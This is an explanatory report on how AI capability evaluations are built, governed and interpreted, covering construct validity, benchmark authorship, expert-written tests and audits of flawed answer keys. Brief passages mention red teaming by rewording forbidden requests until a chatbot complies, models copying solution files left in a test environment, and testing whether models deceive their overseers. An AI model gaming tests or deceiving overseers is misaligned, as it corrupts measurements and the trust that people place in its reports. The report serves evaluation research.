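# Who designs and governs capability evaluations of AI models, and how evaluators' expertise shapes the results

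## What is a capability evaluation, and who does each step?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator sets the model tasks, records how it behaves and turns the record into a score or a verdict. Most models tested today are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and reply with text, computer code or commands to other software. Developers use the results to compare a new model with its rivals and to decide whether to release it. Firms consult the results before buying a model, and regulators consult them before intervening. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that journalists also draw on scores and rankings when they describe the state of AI.

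People build capability evaluations in steps, and at each step someone makes a decision that affects the final score, such as how to define "legal reasoning" or how to word the model's instructions.

### The basic terms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) limits capability evaluations to what a system can and cannot do, such as how many errors a model finds in a piece of code. In *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testing organisations, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, uses a separate term, "propensity evaluation", for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

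A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its questions or tasks are called items. The construct is the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure, which usually can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with the benchmark GSM8K. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school math word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match between the model's short answer and the correct one.

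Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct. Bean and colleagues give an example where it would fail. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence that measurement specialists look for. The items should cover the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to test. Scores should agree with some outside criterion, and they should correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones.

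Elicitation is getting a model to show its best performance, for example by rewriting an instruction that the model keeps misreading. A human baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks. If practising accountants average 70% on a set of tax questions, a model that scores 75% has done better on those questions than the average accountant tested. Red teaming is an attempt to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults, for example by rewording a forbidden request until a chatbot complies.

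An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, describes the usual safety version, in which one group uses AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. Organisations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's state AI institute means help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the term for the difference between one model version and the next. Carro and colleagues exclude experiments on people from capability evaluation because such experiments measure an AI system's effect on people's performance. Results from these experiments and from capability evaluations still inform the same decisions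 about release and safety thresholds.

### From construct to published score

An evaluation starts with the choice of a construct, the thing to be tested. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), who apply social-science measurement to AI testing in *Position*, write that a word such as "reasoning" has a broad range of meanings, and somebody has to narrow it to an explicit definition that names the observable behaviour that counts. The benchmark's developers usually do this, or skip it. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing review 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences in those fields. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they tested, and almost half of those definitions were contested. (Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the review's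 percentages are approximate.) Product teams seem to start even more loosely. Those in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) began with qualities they called "fluffy" and refined them as they went. Wallach and colleagues argue for writing the definition down before anyone builds the test, so that users, policymakers and members of affected groups can debate it, which they can hardly do if the choice exists only in the scoring code.

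Next, somebody writes the items, which determines how hard the test is, what form answers take and which parts of the construct are left out. The benchmark's authors usually do this too. In the 445 benchmarks, they wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of cases, took them from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% and had language models generate them in 31.2%, often mixing the three. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers up to August 2026 and found that the share with model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has stayed near half since. A language model coded the papers for that study, and people checked only whether papers belonged in the collection, so small differences between its figures mean little.

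An item also needs an answer key. Carro and colleagues distinguish the annotator, who settles the right answer before the model runs, from the evaluator, who judges the model's output afterwards (many papers use "annotator" for both). An exam question may come with a key. If an item has none, the benchmark's designers choose who will annotate it. Wallach and colleagues discuss the options for a test that detects text demeaning to social groups. Sociolinguists are trained to spot the linguistic patterns, members of the groups know from experience what such language does, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, probably cost the least but may need more instruction. The designers write the guidelines and the annotators apply them, often for low and unstable pay, as Branford and Kraft note. When no single answer is right, the key is a rubric, a scale with explicit criteria for each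 level. Under the International Network's definition, test-makers develop the rubric together with experts in the subject.

Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline. A team that collects a baseline decides who takes the test, how long they get and what they may look up, and each choice changes the human score that the model is compared with. The International Network asks that baselines themselves be statistically robust, because readers use them to judge whether 10% on a hard test is a strong result or a poor one.

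Then engineers run the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute on its draft guide to this work, names technical staff as the main audience. The engineers choose the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, whether its safeguards stay on, and the harness, which is the software that supplies its tools and memory. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt can compare them directly, but a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of what another could do. Tuning the prompt for each model addresses this problem, but the evaluator may then fit the prompt to the test. The International Network therefore suggests using a handful of the test items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, with that last group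 kept unseen until the tuning is over.

Grading has changed more than any other step. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers up to 2024 and found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a language model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. Wang's figures cover a wider set of papers and use a different coding scheme, so the two sets can't be combined into one series, but they show the direction of the change.

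| Who or what grades (share of papers, January–August; categories overlap) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference answer or a metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| A language model | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Running the model's code or checking the outcome in a test environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

The designers of the test choose the grader, and that choice can affect what the test measures. The International Network warns that automating grading creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can easily score, and asks evaluators to check a sample of automatic marks against human judgement. Carro and colleagues add that a grading model should ideally come from a different family from the model under test, since models tend to favour their own output.

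Interpretation turns a score into a claim about the model. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding whether the claim concerns something observable or a construct, stating the claim, and then checking whether the evidence supports it. Claiming that "the model reasons like a lawyer" requires much more evidence than claiming that "the model answered 90% of these questions correctly", which requires little beyond the test itself. An evaluation's authors interpret the results first, and developers, officials and reporters interpret them later, often without seeing the test items. Bean and colleagues found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of papers, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0%. Official guidance covers interpretation in less depth than running a model. NIST's draft has a part on analysis and reporting, but the International Network's guide doesn't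 cover building tests or interpreting results.

Whoever ran the test usually decides what to publish, and readers can seldom check it against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. When several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reports of tests that bear directly on safety also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three leading developers with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard and found that the companies gave many details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all the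 reports.

One team can carry out all of these steps, but *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assigns them to people in different roles. An expert submits a piece of work from their own field, reviewers give it a verdict like those used at academic conferences, such as "accept" or "major revision", and an engineer turns the description into a working test. If the engineer finds a gap in the logic, the task goes back to the expert. A committee of experts makes the final decision on whether it enters the benchmark.

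### Four kinds of knowledge

An evaluator may bring one or more of four kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of AI systems, such as how a model reacts to a change of wording, or that it may find a solution file left in the test environment and copy it. The second is knowledge of the subject, such as a physician's knowledge of medicine, and it is hard to write a correct answer key without it. The third is knowledge of measurement, which comes from psychology and educational testing or from metrology, the science of measurement. It covers sampling, error and whether a score measures what its name suggests. The fourth comes from living with the problem. Someone who has fought an insurer over a refused claim knows what the letters look like and which questions a person in that position thinks to ask.

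One person can have several of these kinds of knowledge, and finding a single flaw can require several. To see why AIME problems are a poor test of arithmetic in general, someone has to know that the competition bans calculators and so uses convenient numbers, that models are weaker on large numbers, and that a sample of convenient numbers isn't representative. A bookkeeper could add that the numbers in real accounts are rarely convenient.

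In practice, evaluators draw unevenly on the four kinds of knowledge. The product teams in *Results-Actionability Gap* relied on developers' and designers' intuition, user feedback and expert assessment, which correspond roughly to knowledge of the system, the problem and the subject. None of these sources corresponds specifically to knowledge of measurement. The academic benchmarks do not look much better here, since almost half of them offered no evidence of construct validity.

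### An invented example: tenancy advice

In a hypothetical country, a landlord's notice to leave is void if the landlord never registered the tenant's deposit. A machine-learning team wants to know how well a model gives tenancy advice. The team writes 200 multiple-choice questions on the housing statute, takes the answer key from the text of the law, runs the model on the questions and counts 180 correct answers, or 90%. One question describes a landlord who served notice without registering the deposit, and offers four opinions on whether the notice is valid. The model picks the right one.

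A group of housing advisers tests the same model with 100 conversations. In one of them, a volunteer plays a tenant who writes that she has two months to leave and asks whether she has to. She doesn't mention the deposit because she doesn't know it matters. The advisers pass the model only if it asks about the deposit before advising her. The other conversations work the same way, each with its own missing fact, and the model passes 55 of them.

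The two scores differ because the tests measure different constructs. Both teams calculated their scores correctly, and chance doesn't explain the 35-point gap, since the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the first score and 10 for the second. The statute questions measure knowledge of the rules once somebody has picked out the relevant facts. The conversations measure whether the model can get those facts from a person who does not know which ones are relevant, and then apply the rule. The 200 questions might be a good test of "knowledge of tenancy statute", but they cover only a small part of "tenancy advice", a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and the measurement literature call construct underrepresentation.

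Every tenant in the advisers' test leaves out the decisive fact, but some real tenants would mention it, so the 55% is not the rate at which tenants would get sound advice. If one in three left it out, and the model did as well in conversation with the others as it did on the statute questions, the overall rate would be about 78%. Neither team knows what share of tenants actually leave it out. The advisers' case files might supply that figure, people who have faced eviction could explain why facts go missing, and a measurement specialist would have asked for the figure before anyone wrote the conversations. The machine-learning team could add that a one-line instruction to ask questions first might raise the 55% considerably, in which case the low score was partly due to the prompt.

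## Which disciplines and organisations write the tests?

In the tenancy example, the machine-learning team and the housing advisers each tested what their work had taught them to look for. Published evaluations differ in a similar way. University researchers, often with co-authors from companies, write most of the benchmarks at the large AI conferences. Psychologists, security specialists, social scientists and control engineers favour other kinds of test, and the groups seldom combine their methods.

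### Six schools of evaluation

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers into six schools, or "paradigms". They coded each paper for its goals, methods and "culture", meaning who ran the test, why, and from which discipline.

| School (number of papers) | Aim | Usual method | Home discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking (72) | Compare systems | Fixed tasks with objective answers, summed up in an average | None stands out |
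| Evals (13) | Give assurance about safety, or find out what causes unsafe behaviour | Adversarial search for the worst case, often judged by people | Security, biology |
| Construct-oriented (15) | Measure an underlying ability | Controlled tasks and a mathematical model that links ability to answers | Psychology, cognitive science |
| Exploratory (18) | Explain a behaviour | Experiments that rule out rival explanations | AI, psychology, cognitive science |
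| Real-world impact (4) | Measure what changes when people use a system | Trials with people, some of them randomised | Social and clinical sciences |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV (10) | Guarantee a minimum level of performance | Formal definitions, extreme conditions, sometimes proofs | Control theory, software verification |

The numbers add up to more than 125 because a few papers belong to two schools. They aren't shares of the whole field, since the team picked papers for variety and favoured those from the last five years.

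Benchmarking goes back to the 1980s, when research teams began competing on common tasks. If every system faces the same conditions, any difference in their scores should come from the systems. But public items leak into training data, and a score holds only for the kind of item in the test. Researchers in the evals school look for failures instead of averages, so they rely less on a fixed set of questions. A red team that finds a failure gives the developer something concrete to train the model against, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe.

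The construct-oriented and exploratory schools both borrow from psychology, in different ways. One construct-oriented paper used methods from educational testing to estimate models' ability in eighth-grade mathematics, instead of reporting the percentage of questions they got right. Such an estimate can hold up better when the questions change, but it depends on theories of the human mind, which may not fit a language model. Exploratory work starts with a hunch about how a model behaves. The best-known example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. The experimenters cared about the scores only as evidence for or against that hypothesis. Exploratory papers are hard to combine into a general account of a model because each uses a few tests made for one narrow question.

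In one real-world impact study, reviewers judged research ideas written by a language model to be more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. Trials with people are slow, and a model may be out of date before the results appear. Burden and colleagues think this is one reason the real-world impact school is so small. TEVV can offer guarantees, but only to engineers who understand how a system works inside, and that understanding is mostly missing for large language models. Its users therefore work mainly on self-driving cars and similar systems.

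The 200 statute questions in the tenancy example are an example of benchmarking. A real-world impact team would have given the model to tenants and counted how many kept their homes.

According to Burden and colleagues, the developers of the most advanced models commonly combine benchmarking with evals, but other combinations of schools are uncommon. They base this on their reading of the papers. They also published a map in which papers from the same school cluster together, but some clustering was bound to appear because they drew the map from the same features they used to describe the schools. They did not count how often the schools cite one another, which would be a better test of whether the schools learn from one another.

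One practical problem with the separation is that people use the same words for different things. A developer or regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" usually wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a firm that wants to buy the system asks for one to learn whether it can automate a particular job. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring how capable a model is and for identifying the risks it poses, and these tasks call for different schools.

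### What each kind of organisation tests

AI companies test the widest range of things, because they need results for several audiences. They run benchmarks of reasoning and coding to compare a new model with its rivals, and they use red teams to look for dangerous or embarrassing behaviour. Commercial reasons strongly influence which tests they choose. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an employee of one company said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. An interviewee from a university said that companies concentrate on toxic output because their models of corporate risk already include it.

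Nonprofit testers and state institutes mostly belong to the evals school. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons. All three have worked with companies on tests of the companies' models. (How such testers get their money, and what that does to their independence, is a separate question.)

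Universities write tests of nearly every kind, and most of the psychological and exploratory work comes from them or from company research groups. Firms that supply expert-written data have a narrower role. Scale AI, which sells training and test data, built *Humanity's Last Exam* with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a large group of contributors. Its questions are closed-ended and have verifiable answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, contracted mathematicians directly to write the problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. Questions with one checkable answer are well suited to being commissioned from experts, since the buyer can pay for each question and a machine can mark the replies.

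A tester's employer is only a rough guide to the tester's goals, because one company can employ both researchers and "deployers". Burden and colleagues count a company employee who studies models for scientific understanding as a researcher, and reserve "deployer" for people concerned with customers, prices and the brand.

### Who writes conference benchmarks?

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks has the best available count of benchmarks by their authors' employers. It recorded 230 benchmarks with only academic authors, 186 with authors from both universities and companies, 33 with only company authors and 4 others. These add up to 453 rather than 445, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the pattern. About half of the benchmarks had at least one company author, and more than nine in ten had at least one academic author.

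How the team selected the benchmarks limits what these numbers can show. They started with 46,114 papers from their six conferences, covering three from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened the titles and abstracts and cut the list to 522, mostly by removing papers that used existing benchmarks instead of introducing one. The specialist reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445. In a check on 50 randomly chosen papers, the model wrongly excluded one of the nine that people would have kept.

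A search of machine-learning conferences misses tests that companies release without peer review, so 33 is probably far too low a count of companies' own benchmarks. It also misses tests published in specialist venues such as medical journals, where physicians are more likely to be the lead authors. The count records authors' employers but not their training, so it doesn't distinguish a university paper by three computer scientists from one by a computer scientist, a lawyer and a statistician.

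The reviewers classified most of these benchmarks (321) as measuring general capabilities, such as reasoning, and 118 as measuring specific applications. They also checked whether each paper compared its results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing scores on medical exam questions with a model's performance in helping doctors. Only 23 did, and 308 did not. The reviewers judged that another 119 benchmarks needed no comparison because they were already realistic.

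The main text of the review gives the share with such a comparison as 31.2%, which is roughly the 119 and the 23 combined. The 23 alone are about 5%. The figure of 119 also looks too high, given how few benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two reviewers judged how realistic the tasks in the same paper were, they agreed only 32% of the time. The 23 are safer to rely on because a comparison is easier to recognise than realism, though reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a paper made one.

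### Company reports and outside studies

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues asked who publishes evaluations of AI's effects on society. Their study goes beyond strict capability evaluation, but it is the largest comparison of what companies and outsiders report about the same models. It covers seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The team collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own models and other people's. The team also interviewed ten people.

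Annotators scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 to 3. A vague remark that the developer checks for bias earned 1, a benchmark result with little explanation earned 2, and a full account of the method and its limits earned 3. First parties averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The scoring seems to have been consistent, because two people who scored the same item independently gave it the same mark 85% of the time.

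Much of the gap, however, comes from how the team collected the material. The team scored every release report on all seven subjects, giving 0 for any it didn't mention. It found third-party sources by searching for words such as "stereotype", "toxic", "carbon" and "privacy", so each was included because it covered one of those subjects. An outside study of bias received a score for bias and no score, rather than a 0, for carbon emissions. If the team had scored outside studies like company reports, one with a perfect 3 for bias and nothing on the other subjects would have averaged 3/7, or 0.43, which is below the companies' average.

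The published tables allow a rough correction. The 186 release reports produced 1,302 scores, which averaged about 0.56 and included 873 zeros. Where a release report mentioned a subject, it averaged about 1.7. Reports that developers published later averaged about 2. Omitted subjects therefore account for a little over half of the gap, and third parties still score nearly a point higher. The team's regression found the same gap in six of the seven subjects, but it doesn't correct for omissions because it also included the zeros.

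Part of the remaining difference may reflect the type of publication. Third-party papers had to be peer reviewed, and reviewers usually insist that papers describe their data, metrics and limitations, as a score of 3 requires, whereas the company material included blog posts and press releases. Third parties also scored much lower on some subjects than their average suggests. Just over half of their scores concern sensitive content. Their sources on financial cost averaged only about 1, and they had none on labour conditions, where only the developer knows whom it employed and on what terms.

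Two-thirds of release reports had nothing on bias, half had nothing on sensitive content and 92% had nothing on labour. These omissions still matter to someone choosing a model. For example, a hospital that wants to know about bias in the week of a release can't use a study published a year later.

These scores don't measure the quality of the tests, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A team could score a 3 by thoroughly documenting a bias test that recognises only two genders. The paper's abstract calls third-party coverage "more rigorous", which is a stronger claim than the scores support. The study also excludes companies' joint reports with METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, because they cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. It therefore can't show whether outside tests of dangerous capabilities are more or less detailed than companies' own.

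The study's evidence on change over time is more convincing because it compares developers' releases with their own earlier ones under the same rule. Meta reported strong evaluations of bias and harm with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned them vaguely with its most recent release. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One company employee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", and another said that the company played down bias in the current political climate. The researchers recruited the ten interviewees through their own contacts, and seven worked in the United States, so the interviews can suggest reasons for the decline but can't show how common each reason is.

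### Power over benchmarks

Company employees in those interviews describe decisions about what to publish about their own models. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft argue that well-funded companies also influence what everybody else in the field works on. Researchers treat results on a popular benchmark as progress. Those who do well on it gain citations, funding and trust, so researchers direct their work towards it, even if they would have chosen another problem. Any team may then publish an improvement, but turning many such improvements into a product takes a great deal of computing power and a large customer base, so most of the gains go to a few companies.

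Branford and Kraft describe the resulting harms using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which covers social processes that hold back some groups' ability to develop and express themselves. They find four of her five forms of oppression in benchmarking. Exploitation is the transfer of gains just described. Marginalisation affects researchers who can't afford to compete, or whose work doesn't register on the prominent leaderboards, such as work on languages with little digital text. Powerlessness is taking part without a say in the terms, as when data annotators follow a client's guidelines or members of the public have to take a ranking on trust. Cultural imperialism is the treatment of one group's standards as neutral. Their example is Perspective API, an automated scorer of toxic language that became a standard research tool despite its known biases.

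All of this can happen without bad intentions. Branford and Kraft think the harm comes mostly from many small decisions that their makers could each defend, and that the richest companies bear more responsibility because they could change more. They also give examples of worse conduct. For example, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

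They also answer the objections that anybody can publish a benchmark and that some research is bound to be expensive. Few benchmarks become standards, they argue, and researchers who ignore the standards may find that nobody notices their work. They think the expense looks unavoidable only because the benchmarks already define progress as something that requires enormous computing power.

Branford and Kraft's argument is about which benchmarks become standards, so the authorship counts do not directly test it. Only 33 of the 453 benchmarks came from companies alone, but Bean and colleagues counted benchmarks regardless of whether anyone used them. A better test would take the benchmarks that developers cite at release and that leaderboards display, and establish who wrote them, who paid and how good the evidence for their validity was. The argument would be much weaker if many came from poorly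 funded groups, or if well-validated benchmarks regularly displaced famous ones. Branford and Kraft cite earlier research which found that a few elite institutions produce the most influential benchmarks. That is evidence of concentration, but their argument is mainly about AI companies, and an elite institution may be a university.

SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, is a harder case. It began at a university, and companies spent years competing on it. OpenAI later published evidence that leading models had seen some of the answers in training, and stopped using the version it had relied on. This could show that academics can set the standard companies compete on and that a company will give up a flattering measure when it proves faulty, or equally that a large company has the power to retire a standard. If both adopting and abandoning a benchmark count as signs of company power,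 the theory needs a separate way to measure that power, and Branford and Kraft don't offer one.

They also go too far in saying that missing evidence of construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark might be valid even if its designers never checked, just as an uncalibrated thermometer might be accurate. The missing evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can assume these benchmarks are valid.

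Branford and Kraft's claim that benchmarking narrows research is their hardest to test, because it depends on what researchers would have done otherwise. The third-party studies that Reuel and colleagues collected show that many people publish on bias, toxicity and unequal performance. But most of these studies examined popular American models, followed by Chinese models, and few examined less prominent ones. Researchers could learn more by following a language community before and after it gets its own well-known benchmark. Branford and Kraft would expect developers to start collecting data in that language once it affected their scores. If developers ignored the new benchmark, or had already been improving their models in that language, benchmarks would influence the direction of research less than *The Benchmark Trap* supposes.

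## How do subject experts write a test?

Machine-learning researchers can write difficult programming problems, but few could write a difficult question about Biblical Hebrew or hummingbird anatomy and be sure of the answer. Organisers want such questions because models now do well on easier ones. By the time Phan, Gatti and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark that covers many academic subjects. GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and GDPval all rely on subject experts to supply harder material. Later audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath found many mistakes that expert reviewers had missed.

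### From recruitment to release

Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023. Its subtitle describes it as "graduate-level" and "Google-proof", meaning a web search shouldn't be enough to answer its questions. Phan and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that combine expert authors with several stages of review. By 2025 they could also cite it as an example of models quickly going from failing a benchmark to scoring almost perfectly.

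For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and the order of authors depended on how many of their questions were accepted. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, so most accepted questions won no prize.

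Each contributor submitted a question, a short answer and a full solution. Software first put the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of reviewers and organisers picked the final set. They rejected questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, because a machine couldn't mark the reply. Reviewers were told that each review should take about three to five minutes, and they didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five.

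GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, partly because the organisers had removed the questions it could answer. The newer o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, and some of its lead may be because the organisers had not used it to filter questions. A year later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tested newer models on the text-only questions, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.4%. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this is unlikely to be the current record.

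According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem written by Epoch's mathematicians takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a short Python function that a computer can check. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems, which makes it harder for models to pick up the answers in training. The 43 most difficult problems form Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

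OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and it has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. It could train a model on those problems, or tune its prompts and tools to them, while its rivals could not. Epoch discloses the funding and the access on the benchmark's page, which links to a conflict-of-interest statement. This warns readers about a possible advantage but doesn't measure it. Epoch could measure it by publishing each model's score separately for the problems that OpenAI holds and the problems that it doesn't. If OpenAI's models beat their rivals by a wider margin on the problems OpenAI holds, its access would be a likely reason. The comparison would work better on Tiers 1–3, because a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 leaves little room for a difference.

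OpenAI built *GDPval* itself, from the everyday work of 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It required the experts who wrote the tasks to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI says they were "well compensated". Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, often with reference files, and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task would take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times, and five times on average, and the writers revised them between reviews.

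OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public. To grade models on them, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's, without knowing which was which. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Developers have released several generations of models since. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons, averaging over an hour each.

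### What the experts add

Some questions sound difficult but are easy to look up. Experts can avoid writing these because they know things that nobody has written down or that appear only in obscure places. Phan and colleagues accepted questions based on unpublished research and on what contributors had learned from their own experiments. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. After the release, the organisers looked for questions that models answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those that a person could easily look up on the web.

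Reviewers can't look up the answers to such questions either. In the later audits, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled whether an answer was right, and the other reviewers had missed it. A question that tests rare knowledge needs a reviewer who has that knowledge and enough time to use it, but the original review of Humanity's Last Exam allowed only a few minutes per question.

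Experts also know what counts as good work in their occupation. GDPval's graders considered structure, style, format and relevance as well as accuracy. GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A test that compares short answers with a key can't detect faults like these, which a client would notice at once.

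Some of these faults came from the way OpenAI ran the model. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting its work. With this prompt, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points.

### The cost of keeping only what models fail

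Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a benchmark harder, but it also keeps questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong, so the question goes into the benchmark.

Suppose that experts submit 10,000 questions and that 5% have the wrong answer in the key. Models match the key on 80% of the sound questions but on only 5% of the faulty ones, because matching a wrong answer means making the same mistake as the question's author. The organisers keep every question the models fail.

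| | Submitted | Models match the key | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 9,500 | 80% | 1,900 |
| Questions with a wrong key | 500 | 5% | 475 |
| All questions | 10,000 | | 2,375 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | | 20% |

The filter removes most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 20% although nobody has made a new mistake. In general, let *e* be the share of submissions with a wrong key, *a* the rate at which models match the key on sound questions, and *b* the rate at which they match it on faulty ones. Then:

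error rate after filtering = *e*(1 − *b*) / [*e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

Filtering with stronger models leaves a larger share of faulty questions. If the models answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, only 475 sound questions would remain alongside the 475 faulty ones, and half of the benchmark would be wrong. Human review after the filter helps only as far as the reviewers can spot wrong answer keys. If the error rate were 20% and reviewers caught half of the faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones, 11% of the remaining questions would still be faulty. Without that review, a model that knew every answer would score only about 80%, and readers would probably take the missing 20% for a lack of knowledge.

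The starting rate of 5% is hypothetical, but ordinary exams contain errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models' statistical reasoning, tested a group of models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam material, and found two with wrong answers in the key, both from a high-school exam. That is about 3% of the questions, and the true rate could be higher, since the researchers didn't recheck questions where more models' answers matched the key. The other questions that nearly every model missed were difficult, needed an image or referred back to another question.

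### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues asked experts to audit two samples of 200 questions, and let the original authors respond to objections. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%.

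FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a higher figure. A forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes its finding that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using one of its own agents and independent experts. Published work supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

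Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert objected. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from the rule for settling disputes. FutureHouse's rule may be too strict for an exam that deliberately includes findings from contributors' own experiments, which may not yet be in the literature. The organisers' rule may be too lenient because it considers the views of question authors, who have credit, and perhaps a prize, at stake.

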